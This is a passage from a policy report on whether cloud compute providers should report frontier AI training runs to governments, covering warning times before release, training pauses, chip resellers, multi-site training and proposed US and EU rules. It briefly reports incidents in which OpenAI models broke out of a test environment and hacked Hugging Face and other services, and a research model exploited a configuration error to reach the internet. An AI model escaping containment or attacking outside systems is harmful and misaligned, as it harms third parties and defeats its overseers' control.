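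Later models have moved faster. OpenAI's system card for o1, a 2024 series of models that reason at length before answering, reports that outside testers began testing early versions at the start of August 2024. OpenAI released o1-preview on September 12. Testing of the full o1 began in October, and OpenAI released it on December 5. The testers received versions from different stages of training, so training and testing overlapped. A provider asked to report "the end of training" might not have had a clear date to give.

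In 2026 OpenAI developed a model codenamed Spud. Palazzolo and Efrati, in *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps 'Spud' AI Model*, reported that chief executive Sam Altman had told staff that its initial development was complete. Law (2026), in *OpenAI Raises $122 Billion, Kills Sora and Reveals a Model Called Spud*, dates the end of pre-training to March 24 and says the company expected to release the model within weeks. If that meant four to six weeks, a report due 15 days after training ended would have given 13 to 27 days of warning. Both accounts came out before any release, so they describe OpenAI's intentions, and the actual gap between training and release may have been longer.

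GPT-6 Astra is the closest real match for the 100,000-chip example. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained it on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, in the company's largest training run so far, and began releasing it on September 3. No official start date appears to be public, but *GPT 6*, an independent tracking page, estimates that training started around January and pre-training ended around July. If those estimates are right, a report on the start of training would have given 200 to 230 days of warning, and a report on the end of pre-training would have given 19 to 49 days.

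The tracker's dates are rough, and at least one conflicts with OpenAI's own account. The tracker lists OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning as running from August 14 to 28, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated August 18, already describes a two-week pause in the past tense, with only the largest planned run and some other work still on hold. The estimates are precise enough to tell months from weeks, but not to compare deadlines a few days apart.

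| Model | Earlier event | Release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Training complete by August 2022 | March 14, 2023 | 195–225 days |
| o1-preview | Outside testing from early August 2024 | September 12, 2024 | About 5–6 weeks |
| o1 | Outside testing from October 2024 | December 5, 2024 | 35–65 days |
| Spud | Pre-training complete on March 24, 2026 | Expected within weeks | A few weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | Pre-training complete around July 2026 (unconfirmed) | September 3, 2026 | 34–64 days |

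The table can't establish an industry trend because all of its models come from one company and the events it lists aren't equivalent. But these examples make an end-of-training trigger look risky. With quarterly filing, it could provide no warning before release. If Astra's pre-training ended after July 15, the next filing date would have been October 15, six weeks after the release.

Faster hardware is shrinking the delay caused by reporting a training run when it passes 10<sup>26</sup> operations rather than when it starts. According to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest model*, Astra was trained on chips from Nvidia's Grace Blackwell generation. A B200 from that generation has about 2.3 times the processing performance of an H100 by BIS's measure. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 B200s would pass 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 13 days,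 compared with 29 for Larch's cluster. PC Gamer also mentions plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online, which would need just over three days. For clusters like these, a 15-day filing deadline would cause more delay than waiting for the threshold.

### Internal use before release

The formula counts warning time up to release because that date is public. Officials who care about what a model can do inside the company have less time than the formula implies. If Larch's staff start using the new model on July 1 and the reporting deadline is 15 days, the contract report gives 156 days of warning, the report on the start of training gives 107 days, and the report on passing 10<sup>26</sup> operations gives 79 days. The end-of-training report arrives on July 3, two days after internal use begins.

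OpenAI was running Astra internally by August 7, 27 days before its release, and may have started much earlier. On that day the company decided that the model might have critical hacking abilities, and it then extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. OpenAI's system card for Astra describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. A company that runs such an evaluation should be able to tell the government when a model passed it. The compute provider can't, because staff using the new model produce much the same chip and network readings as customers using an old one, and the staff may be using another provider's hardware.

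A model can also affect the outside world during testing. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes how, in July, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI says Astra wasn't involved. For a government worried about this kind of accident, the warning period ends when a developer first gives a capable model access to tools, which can happen during reinforcement learning. A report on the contract or the start of pre-training would normally come before that, but a report on the end of training might not.

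### One training run, several models

A developer can build several products on the same base model by repeating only the post-training. OpenAI was already preparing successors to Astra before releasing the first version. *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release, says the company had held back larger reinforcement-learning runs for "future versions of Astra" and had restarted its large frontier run on August 28. OpenAI hasn't explained how those versions relate to the original pre-training run. The shared name and the focus on reinforcement learning make a common base likely, but a developer can keep a product name after training a new base.

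The formula overstates the warning for later models. If Larch releases a second model on December 15 using the same base, the formula gives 323 days of warning from the January contract report. But officials may have closed the file after the first release in September, and the January report would have given them no reason to expect a second model.

Larch might not have to file a new report for a second model either. BIS's September 2024 proposal defined "training run" broadly enough to include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but it would have required companies to report only runs that used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Larch's reinforcement learning for the second model could easily use fewer and go unreported, unless the rule set a lower threshold for such runs. Officials could also treat a closing report on a large pre-training run as the start of a period in which several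 models might appear, and ask the developer about its plans every few months.

### Pauses, changes of plan and cancelled runs

Reports describe plans that developers often revise. OpenAI interrupted its training twice in the summer and autumn of 2026, and a provider would have struggled to describe either interruption correctly.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, while smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. It kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. A compute provider might have seen almost no change if other work filled the idle chips. Otherwise, it might have mistaken the two-week drop in activity for the end of training and filed a closing report. Officials would then have expected a finished model while OpenAI still had more training to do.

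The September pause was shorter. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* (2026), OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on October 1. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the company did not announce this until October 23.

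If a provider had noticed this pause when it began, around September 20, and had 15 days to report it, officials might not have received the notice until October 5, four days after training resumed. A second notice, about the restart, would have been due by October 16, a week before the public heard. The provider could have measured the drop in activity but probably wouldn't have known the cause, which mattered more. A rule requiring updates only for stoppages longer than about 30 days would be more sensible, leaving shorter ones to the developer, who can explain them.

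Delays in releasing a model also lengthen the lead time. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official who said that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about its plan to delay Astra. Some of the time before Astra's release therefore came from OpenAI's decision to wait. A reporting rule that appears to give ample warning based on Astra's dates could give much less for a model released on schedule.

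If Larch abandons its run on May 1, there is no release date, so there is no lead time to calculate. The January report will have alerted officials to a model that never appears. A closing report, due by May 16, would show that the run had stopped, but not whether it might resume elsewhere. Cancelled runs also make it hard to judge how well reporting works. If officials look back only at released models, every report will seem to have been followed by a release. They would also need to count abandoned runs, which developers rarely disclose.

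A report can give less warning when a customer expands its plans. Under BIS's cloud proposal, a job that began below the reporting threshold would have become reportable once changed arrangements meant it could produce a covered model. If Larch had ordered compute for a small model and expanded the order on May 1, a report at the 15-day deadline would have given 123 days of warning before the September release. That is 110 fewer than in the original example, although the provider would have met its deadline in both.

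### Early and vague, or late and precise

Larch's January report describes a run that may never happen and gives a wide range for its compute, while the July report confirms that the run took place and gives a much narrower range. The two reports are useful for different decisions.

The January report is enough for steps that take a long time but waste little if the run falls through. Officials could find out who controls Larch, ask for a contact at the company and reserve time with specialist testers. The July report is a better basis for assigning those testers to Larch and setting dates, because by then a model probably exists. But with at most 75 days left, it would be late to start recruiting them. A report between these two, when the run passes 10<sup>26</sup> operations, could help officials choose among several companies that had signed large contracts, since some of those contracts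 would have turned out to be for running chatbots.

Neither report would support a decision that depends on the model's abilities, such as whether to warn software companies about new kinds of cyberattack. OpenAI had preliminary evidence by August 7 that Astra had critical hacking abilities, and it published its firm conclusion on September 1, two days before the release. No record of chips or operations could have revealed those abilities. A contract report could have helped officials get to know the company months earlier, so they had someone to call when the evidence appeared.

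If a government could require only one report, it should choose an early, vague one over a later, precise one. Officials who know about a run can ask the developer for better figures later, while waiting for precise figures first would lose them months of warning. Acting on a vague report also has little downside as long as the response is a phone call or a reserved place in a testing schedule.

The case for the contract trigger is weaker when a developer leases a whole site for several years, because it can then carry out many runs without signing anything new. It can also move chips from one use to another. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* describes OpenAI's plan to close its video app, Sora, partly to free up computing capacity for Spud. Officials can learn from a contract report on such a customer who has the capacity for a frontier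 run, but the report could come years too early for them to know when to expect a model.

For long leases, the provider should therefore also report the start of each very large run. If it can't read the chip counters, it should ask the customer for the date. In Larch's case this would give 184 days of warning with a 15-day deadline, or 194 with a five-day one. The shorter deadline is reasonable for a customer whose identity and ownership the provider has already reported, since the new notice needs little more than a date and the number of chips.

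## Which training runs provider reports would miss

Larch Models, the fictional developer in the sample report, is an easy case because it rents all its chips from one American company. If it owned the cluster, rented from a Malaysian firm or split the run among several sites, it could train much the same model in about the same time, but the government might receive a weaker report or none.

### Who trains where

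Two of the five leading American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, depend heavily on other companies' data centers. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* (October 2025) notes that both have historically relied on larger partners to build for them, and suggests that electricity companies are wary of huge contracts with young firms that might go bankrupt. xAI built its own data center in Memphis, and Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several neighbouring buildings. In China, Alibaba runs its own cloud business. It is also the largest customer of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, according to a Financial Times report cited in UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*.

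| Developer | Training hardware | Latest evidence | Could an outside provider report its runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mostly rented | Partners' data centers, October 2025; Stargate site in Texas, September 2026 | Yes |
| Anthropic | Mostly rented | Partners' data centers, October 2025 | Yes |
| Google | Owned | Gemini 2.5, October 2025 | No |
| Meta | Mostly owned | Sastry and colleagues, early 2024 | Mostly no |
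| xAI | Owned | Memphis data center, October 2025 | No |
| Mistral | Unclassified | None firm enough | Only if it rents |
| DeepSeek | Unclassified | None firm enough | Only if it rents |
| Alibaba | Mixed | Own cloud, 2024; Megaspeed, 2026 | Only for rented capacity |

Most of this evidence is at least a year old, and a developer that rented chips in October 2025 may have built its own cluster since. An American rule would cover Mistral and DeepSeek only when they rent from a provider that must report to the US government, and French and Chinese cloud companies have no duty to do so.

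A reporting duty on companies that serve outside customers would therefore cover two of the five American developers. It would probably have missed the largest known training run of 2025. According to Epoch AI, that run was for Grok 4, a model from xAI, which had its own data center.

Even OpenAI's row is unclear. Axios described the Texas site where OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's, but a data-center company called Crusoe has been developing it. A landlord that supplies only a building and electricity has no record of chip-hours. A rule written for companies that rent out accelerators wouldn't apply if an AI developer installed its own chips in a leased building, because it would be renting only space. Lawmakers would have to specify who reports when the landlord, the chip owner and the cluster operator are three different companies.

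### When the owner is the developer

Lawmakers could close most of this gap by requiring developers that own their compute to report on themselves, as BIS proposed in September 2024. Reports would then cover all five American developers, but outside companies would file them for only two.

If Larch owned its cluster, it would supply every line of the specimen report itself. It could understate the number of chips or file a month late, and there would be no provider invoices to check the report against. A provider may have its own conflict of interest, as Microsoft did with OpenAI, but it has to bill for the chips, so a false report would require both companies to keep false accounts.

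Chip sellers' records could replace some of the missing evidence. Nvidia knows roughly how many chips it has sold to Meta or xAI, though not how those chips are being used. Google designs its own TPUs, so it has no comparable outside seller. Agencies can also estimate the size of some developer-owned clusters from satellite images and power permits.

Self-reporting would depend heavily on enforcement. Egan and Heim cite the US Bank Secrecy Act, which required banks to report large cash transactions. Regulators didn't enforce the rule from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985. Egan and Heim suggest rewarding employees who report violations, which would be especially useful for in-house clusters because the only witnesses work for the developer.

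A reporting duty limited to rented clusters probably wouldn't persuade many developers to build their own, because building is so expensive. At the $12 million per megawatt cited by Epoch AI, a 100-megawatt building for Larch's cluster would cost about $1.2 billion, excluding chips. But developers also build clusters for other reasons, and when they do, their runs no longer appear in providers' records.

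### Shenzhen University and the reseller problem

In 2024 Reuters reviewed more than 50 tender documents that Chinese institutions had posted in public databases. It found at least 11 state-linked entities that had sought restricted American technology or cloud services, according to VOA's *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud, rivals to access US chips, AI*. One was Shenzhen University, which spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an Amazon Web Services account with access to Nvidia A100 and H100 chips. Renting out time on these export-controlled chips was legal.

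The university got the account through an intermediary, Yunda Technology, so Amazon could have known who its direct customer was without knowing who was using the chips.

Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* uses the case to argue for mandatory identity checks, since it came to light only because journalists searched procurement records. That is a fair argument, but frontier reporting would have missed the case too. At $1.80 per H100-hour, $28,000 buys about 15,600 chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, that provides 2.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, less than a four-thousandth of 10<sup>26</sup>.

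A larger order in the same documents is a clearer example of the reseller problem. An institute of the University of Science and Technology of China wanted to rent 500 servers with eight A100s each. A company in Hefei won the contract, but the procurement document didn't name the cloud provider, and Reuters couldn't identify it. The order was still too small for a frontier cluster, since 4,000 A100s at 40% utilisation would need more than six years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

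BIS's January 2024 cloud proposal would have required foreign resellers to pass reports up to the American provider. Egan and Heim suggested that providers investigate anyone a customer sublets its compute to. Both methods depend on the reseller telling the truth about its customers. At frontier scale the provider has more leverage, because it can refuse to sign the contract until the reseller names the users.

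### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is harder to cover because it buys chips instead of reselling an American company's cloud service. According to a New York Times investigation that Shilov recounts in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, Megaspeed began in 2023 as the Singapore offshoot of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors. It then spent roughly $2 billion on Nvidia processors.

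Two billion dollars is enough to buy a frontier cluster. Epoch AI estimates that a rack of 72 GB200 chips costs $3 million, so $2 billion would buy about 48,000 chips, with roughly the processing power of 109,000 H100s. These figures indicate only the rough scale, because Megaspeed also bought older chips and may have spread its chips over several sites.

The American investigation of Megaspeed began in 2024. The government's chronology appears in dpa-AFX's *US Govt. Confirms Investigating Megaspeed Over Chip Exports*. Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected the company with Singaporean officials. The Justice Department later took over the criminal case.

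The parties still disagree about where the chips went and whether Nvidia kept supplying them. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, received large shipments for eight months after the "no sell" date, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Nvidia replied that it had the Commerce Department's permission. Nvidia's review in December 2025 found no evidence that chips had been diverted, and Megaspeed says it has complied with export controls.

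Malaysia is conducting its own inquiry into whether any AI chips left the country. According to Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI*, the trade ministry said that Speedmatrix rents data-center space and does not need a permit to import AI chips. Since July 2025, Speedmatrix has needed a permit to send American AI chips out of the country, and the ministry says it never issued one.

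The Megaspeed case is almost as troubling for early visibility if the smuggling allegation is false. Even if every chip stayed in Malaysia and served Alibaba legally, American officials received no routine report of who was using them or for what. The January 2024 proposal would not have covered Megaspeed when it rented out chips it owned. If Megaspeed did smuggle chips into China, they might now be in clusters that no foreign government hears about.

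Even if Megaspeed itself had been required to report, its report might not have been independent. *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) describes a loan to Megaspeed from Apex, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, and says Speedmatrix pledged its entire business as collateral. A provider in that position has good reason to protect its largest customer. A check of shareholders might not reveal the connection, because a lender can have influence without owning shares, and Nvidia says Megaspeed has no Chinese shareholders.

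The Commerce Department put Megaspeed and Apex on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, on November 23, 2026. Alibaba called Apex's listing a mistake and said Apex had never diverted controlled chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had earlier asked whether Nvidia was selling to "what were obviously pass-through shell companies", but that remains an accusation.

Experts also dispute how much the listing will change. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* quotes Chris McGuire, a former White House official, who thinks the listing will have essentially no effect on Megaspeed's chip purchases because it doesn't cover chips made abroad. According to the article, however, a separate worldwide control already covers advanced chips. If so, Megaspeed will have to apply for a licence, and officials will at least see what it tries to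 buy.

The business model doesn't depend on Megaspeed. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’* cites New York Times reporting on A201, a Malaysian data center due to open in 2027 and expected to supply a Chinese technology giant. BIS's November 2026 rule would require a licence for such arrangements above its threshold, so chip exports are a more promising source of information about these customers than reports from American cloud providers.

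### One run on several sites

A provider can miss part of a run even when everyone is honest. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two practices that people often confuse: distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates distant sites, and decentralised training, which can pool the spare computers of many owners over the internet. Frontier developers already use distributed training. *Multicluster training*, a set of technical notes, records that Google trained Gemini across multiple sites and that OpenAI confirmed using several clusters for GPT-4.5.

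The usual method of training a model across several sites is to keep a copy at each site and exchange gradients after every step, much as the chips in a single cluster do. NVIDIA tested this on a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centers about 1,000 kilometres apart. Utilisation fell from 51% at a single site to 49% across the two, so the pair was about 96% as efficient.

Epoch AI modelled a training run of 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations split across 23 American sites joined by 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre. The run would take at most 5% longer than on one campus, and the network would add less than 1% to construction costs. No one has built such a system, and Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses as long as they can get enough power.

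Google's DiLoCo method needs much less communication. Each site trains alone for *H* steps, and only then do the sites combine their results. With *M* sites, the combined change is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\theta_{\text{start}}-\theta_m\right)$$

where *θ*<sub>start</sub> is the shared model at the beginning of the interval and *θ*<sub>m</sub> is site *m*'s version at the end. An optimiser uses this average to update the shared model, and the sites start again from there. Exchanging results every *H* steps instead of every step cuts the total traffic by a factor of *H*.

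A 2026 version also lets training continue at the other sites when one fails. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2–5 gigabits per second, which existing connections between data centers can often provide. Google's Gemma 4 models trained with this method averaged 64.1% on benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for those trained conventionally.

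These runs were far from the frontier. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), the Google team trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, or about 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations by the usual rule of thumb. The team used only thousands of physical chips, and its results for up to 2.4 million chips come from simulated hardware failures. It found no meaningful loss of quality with eight groups of chips, but an earlier analysis of the original DiLoCo, cited in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), found that going from one group to eight was equivalent to losing a third of the training compute.

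The effect on reporting depends on who owns the sites. Sometimes one cloud company runs all of them. Microsoft, for instance, has built a network to join its data centers in different regions for large training runs. Such a company can add up the chip-hours across its sites, provided the rule doesn't count each data center separately. Executive Order 14110 counted each cluster separately.

Suppose instead that Larch can't find 100,000 free chips at any one company and rents 50,000 from each of two providers. Each provider reports an order for 108 million chip-hours and about half of the run's operations. Officials would see the same customer and dates on both forms but couldn't tell whether Larch was training one large model or two smaller ones. Heavy traffic between the sites would suggest a single run, but with DiLoCo that traffic could be small enough to look like ordinary business traffic.

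Reinforcement learning is even easier to divide, because the chips that generate answers don't need to be near the chips that update the model. INTELLECT-2, a project by the start-up Prime Intellect, generated answers on more than 800 scattered machines. According to Epoch AI, these machines used four times as much compute as the ones doing the training. In a similar project, a provider that hosted only the training would see a fifth of the compute, and a provider that hosted only the answer generation would see activity that looked like a chatbot service.

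Volunteer networks are a smaller problem for now. The largest pre-training runs over the internet have used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier models. The biggest active network that Epoch AI found sustains 9 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second and would need three and a half years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The compute used by these projects has grown about twentyfold a year, four times as fast as for frontier training, but Epoch AI doubts that they will gather frontier amounts of compute this decade. Scaling to 10,000 participants might require six times as many operations for the same result.

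Customers might also divide their work among providers to stay under a threshold. Egan and Heim propose that providers share information to detect this, but American antitrust law may restrict such sharing between competitors. They point to an official statement that sharing information about cybersecurity threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and suggest that Congress could pass a law protecting similar sharing among compute providers. A technique called private set intersection would let two providers identify shared customers without revealing the rest of their customer lists.

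Having the government do the matching would be simpler. Providers could report orders above a lower threshold, and an agency could add up each customer's orders, so Amazon would never learn what Larch was renting from Google. The agency would receive more reports about ordinary work, and a customer could still defeat the matching by using several shell companies. Egan and Heim recommend spot checks to catch this, which are practical because so few customers rent at this scale.

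### Domestic, allied and rival developers

Coverage of American developers could be nearly complete, but Congress would have to extend provider reporting to domestic customers and require cluster owners to report on themselves. The main weakness would then be the quality of the reports, since most of the developers in the table that own their clusters would be describing their own runs.

For developers in allied countries, coverage depends on the provider. If a French company rents from Microsoft, an American rule could reach the contract, but the French government might not learn of the run even though the US government would. If the company rents from a European cloud or builds its own cluster, the United States needs a European government to adopt a similar rule and share the results. Egan and Heim estimated in 2023 that Europe had about a quarter of the world's data centers. They warned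 that a reporting rule adopted only by the United States could push privacy-minded customers towards foreign providers.

They therefore proposed an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets common standards against money laundering. They thought the United States could press reluctant countries by threatening to withhold chips, but expected goodwill to work better. Some governments are starting to collect related information for their own reasons. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). Those figures would show where a large run was possible, but not who was training.

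Provider reports would mostly miss Chinese developers, because no American provider is involved when they train on their own clusters at home and no Chinese cloud company would report to Washington. Export licences give officials a partial view of these developers' computing capacity. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 11, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Tencent's allocation alone is larger than Larch's cluster. But none of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of its H200 chips to China. Officials who assumed that the licensed chips were already in use would have badly overestimated what these companies could train with them.

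Provider reporting is therefore often least likely to cover the training runs a government knows least about. American officials can already call OpenAI and Anthropic, whose rented clusters are the easiest to cover. They know much less about a Chinese developer's domestic cluster or the customers of a company like Megaspeed, and requiring American clouds to report would tell them little more about either. The important exception is an unknown start-up that rents 50,000 chips from an American cloud, because officials could first learn of it from the provider's report.

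## Notice from developers themselves

American officials know more about OpenAI than about Megaspeed's customers partly because OpenAI gives them information. Provider reports would be largely redundant if developers already told governments who was training what, at what scale and since when, but developers in the United States mostly don't. American rules generally require developers to disclose information when they release a model or when something goes wrong, and officials may get voluntary access a few weeks before a release. The European Union asks for notice much sooner.

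### The European two-week clock

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that threshold, or of it becoming known that the model will meet it. The second condition matters more because developers usually know the rough size of a run before it starts.

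Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a developer should estimate a model's total training compute before its large pre-training run begins, and notify the Commission within two weeks if the estimate reaches the threshold. One of the estimation methods in the guidelines is the same formula a cloud company would apply to its billing records.

Suppose that Larch Models, the fictional developer in the earlier examples, plans to sell its model in Europe. If it makes the estimate on January 11, the day it signs for the chips, its notice is due on January 25, at about the same time as the provider's first report. If it waits until February 28, the day before training starts, the notice is due on March 14, which is still 186 days before release. If Larch ignored the guidelines and counted from the moment the run passes 10<sup>25</sup> operations, it would delay the notice by only a few more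 days, because its cluster reaches that total in under three days. A developer with a tenth as many chips would delay its notice by about a month.

This is the best existing example of early notice from developers, but it has gaps. The Act applies to companies that put models on the European market, so a developer that trains a model only for its own research may not have to give notice. Developers notify the European Commission, which doesn't have to tell the US government. The Commission can also designate a model it wasn't notified about, but it first has to learn that the model exists, and the Act doesn't require cloud companies to report their customers' training runs. The Commission couldn't fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, so it is too early to know how reliably they comply.

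### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers a developer as soon as it starts training a model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. But the developer doesn't have to announce the run. Its first duty for a particular model is to publish a transparency report by the day of release.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. A summary could reveal an unreleased model, but it might not arrive before the model's release. If Larch had that much revenue and its staff started using the new model on July 1, the next summary might not be due until the end of September, after the release on September 16.

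New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar to California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, instead of California's 15 days, and requires large developers to register with the state. Officials learn from registration that a company exists and whom to contact, but not when its next training run begins.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks, which explain how they handle dangerous capabilities. Officials might learn from a good framework what Larch would do if its model learned to write malware, but not that Larch had been training on 100,000 chips since March.

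### Voluntary access in Washington

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to their major new models before and after release. The institute, part of the Commerce Department, is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Agreements like these are a good way to learn what a model can do, but they are less useful for learning about it early, because testers need a model to test. CAISI staff may hear about a model sooner while arranging the tests, but that depends on what the company chooses to tell them.

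President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 encourages developers to give federal agencies access to new frontier models up to 30 days before release. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) calls these reviews voluntary. The administration had previously shown little interest in such checks. Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) dates this change in attitude to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unprecedented hacking abilities.

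The framework has operated since August, so GPT-6 Astra's release gives a rough idea of how much warning the framework can provide. Access under it could have begun no earlier than August 4, thirty days before the release. OpenAI publicly warned about the model's hacking abilities on August 7, so officials could have learned of them through the framework at most three days before everyone else. OpenAI may well have told them more in private, as it reportedly did about its plan to delay the release. No public record appears to show when agencies first had access to Astra.

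Developers may also be under more pressure to take part than "voluntary" suggests. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that a bill requiring government approval before each release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If so, a well-known developer would find it hard to refuse a review. But even a compulsory review in the last month would come more than 200 days after a provider's report on Larch's contract.

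On September 29 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on what the administration calls super intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the accord is voluntary, and the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The White House has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report. The accord's reported terms don't require anyone to tell the government when a training run starts, though an auditor with good access would probably hear about a large one early. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest cloud companies, didn't sign.

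### The bills before Congress

Hashim and colleagues count three serious frontier AI bills: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released the SAFE AI Act draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an outline for legislation two days earlier. The table shows how soon each proposal would require a developer to deal with the government or an outside evaluator about a new model.

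| Proposal | First required step for a new model | Who examines it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Public report at or before release; for large developers, quarterly summaries of risks from internal use | Private verifiers, at the very largest developers |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Private verifiers |
| SAFE AI Act, December draft | Testing before internal use or release | Government evaluators inside the company |
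| Anthropic's outline, November | Risk assessment before training | Independent evaluators inside the company |

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) does not require developers to give notice when they start training a model. Like SB 53, it covers a company that has started a run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and it counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. But the company's first duty concerning a particular model is to publish a report when or before it releases the model.

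Large developers would also have to register before they could develop or operate a frontier model. They would give their business names, addresses and three contacts, and privately held companies would also list everyone who owned at least 5% of the company. The form has no question about whether the company is training a model or how many chips it is using, so a regulator would know whom to contact but would not learn from the form when a training run was under way.

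The largest companies would face closer supervision. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines this top tier as companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would have to hire a licensed private verifier, which could see their records and systems at any time and would report to the government at least every six months. These reports might reveal a run in progress, but Larch's whole run, from March 1 to June 18, could fit between two of them.

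The bill would let the regulator raise the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold but not lower it. This is an odd choice, because if training methods keep improving, developers could fall below the threshold even as their models become more capable.

Trahan has since revised the bill. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. The July version would have blocked new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting, and Trahan's office named SB 53 and the RAISE Act among its targets. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the revised version would keep more protective state laws, so companies would be less likely to be released from a state duty without an equivalent federal duty replacing it.

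The SAFE AI Act would probably give officials the most knowledge of training, although its stated purpose is safety. Government evaluators working inside a company would almost certainly notice a run that occupied most of its chips. CAISI could also limit how fast capabilities grow or the "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is the obvious input to limit, and officials can't enforce a limit without knowing how much a company uses. They would need regular figures from developers and a way to check them, and cloud companies' records would be well suited to that. But Hashim and colleagues note that most of the Act's measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months, and the draft still has to become law.

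Amodei's outline would apply earliest in a model's development. It includes mandatory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. If the company had to send the assessment to an agency, officials would learn of a training run before it started and have the developer's own account of what it expected the model to do, but if the company only had to keep the assessment on file, they might learn nothing until an inspection.

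None of the four proposals appears to put any duty on compute providers. The July text of FRONTIER doesn't, and published accounts of the others describe duties only for developers and their evaluators. Some earlier bills did address hardware. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* defined a "covered data center" using the same threshold of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second as Executive Order 14110. The focus has since moved towards testing finished models and supervising the companies that build them.

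Other proposals would be even less useful for early visibility. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would cover a system only if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million. If a company offers the system to others, the system must also have earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year, and a model still in training has earned nothing.

It is unclear whether any of this will pass. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects the new Democratic majorities to press for rules on frontier models, but warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of those rules uncertain.

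### Provider reports and developer notice compared

The table compares a short provider report, triggered by the contract, with the notices that developers give now or would give under current proposals.

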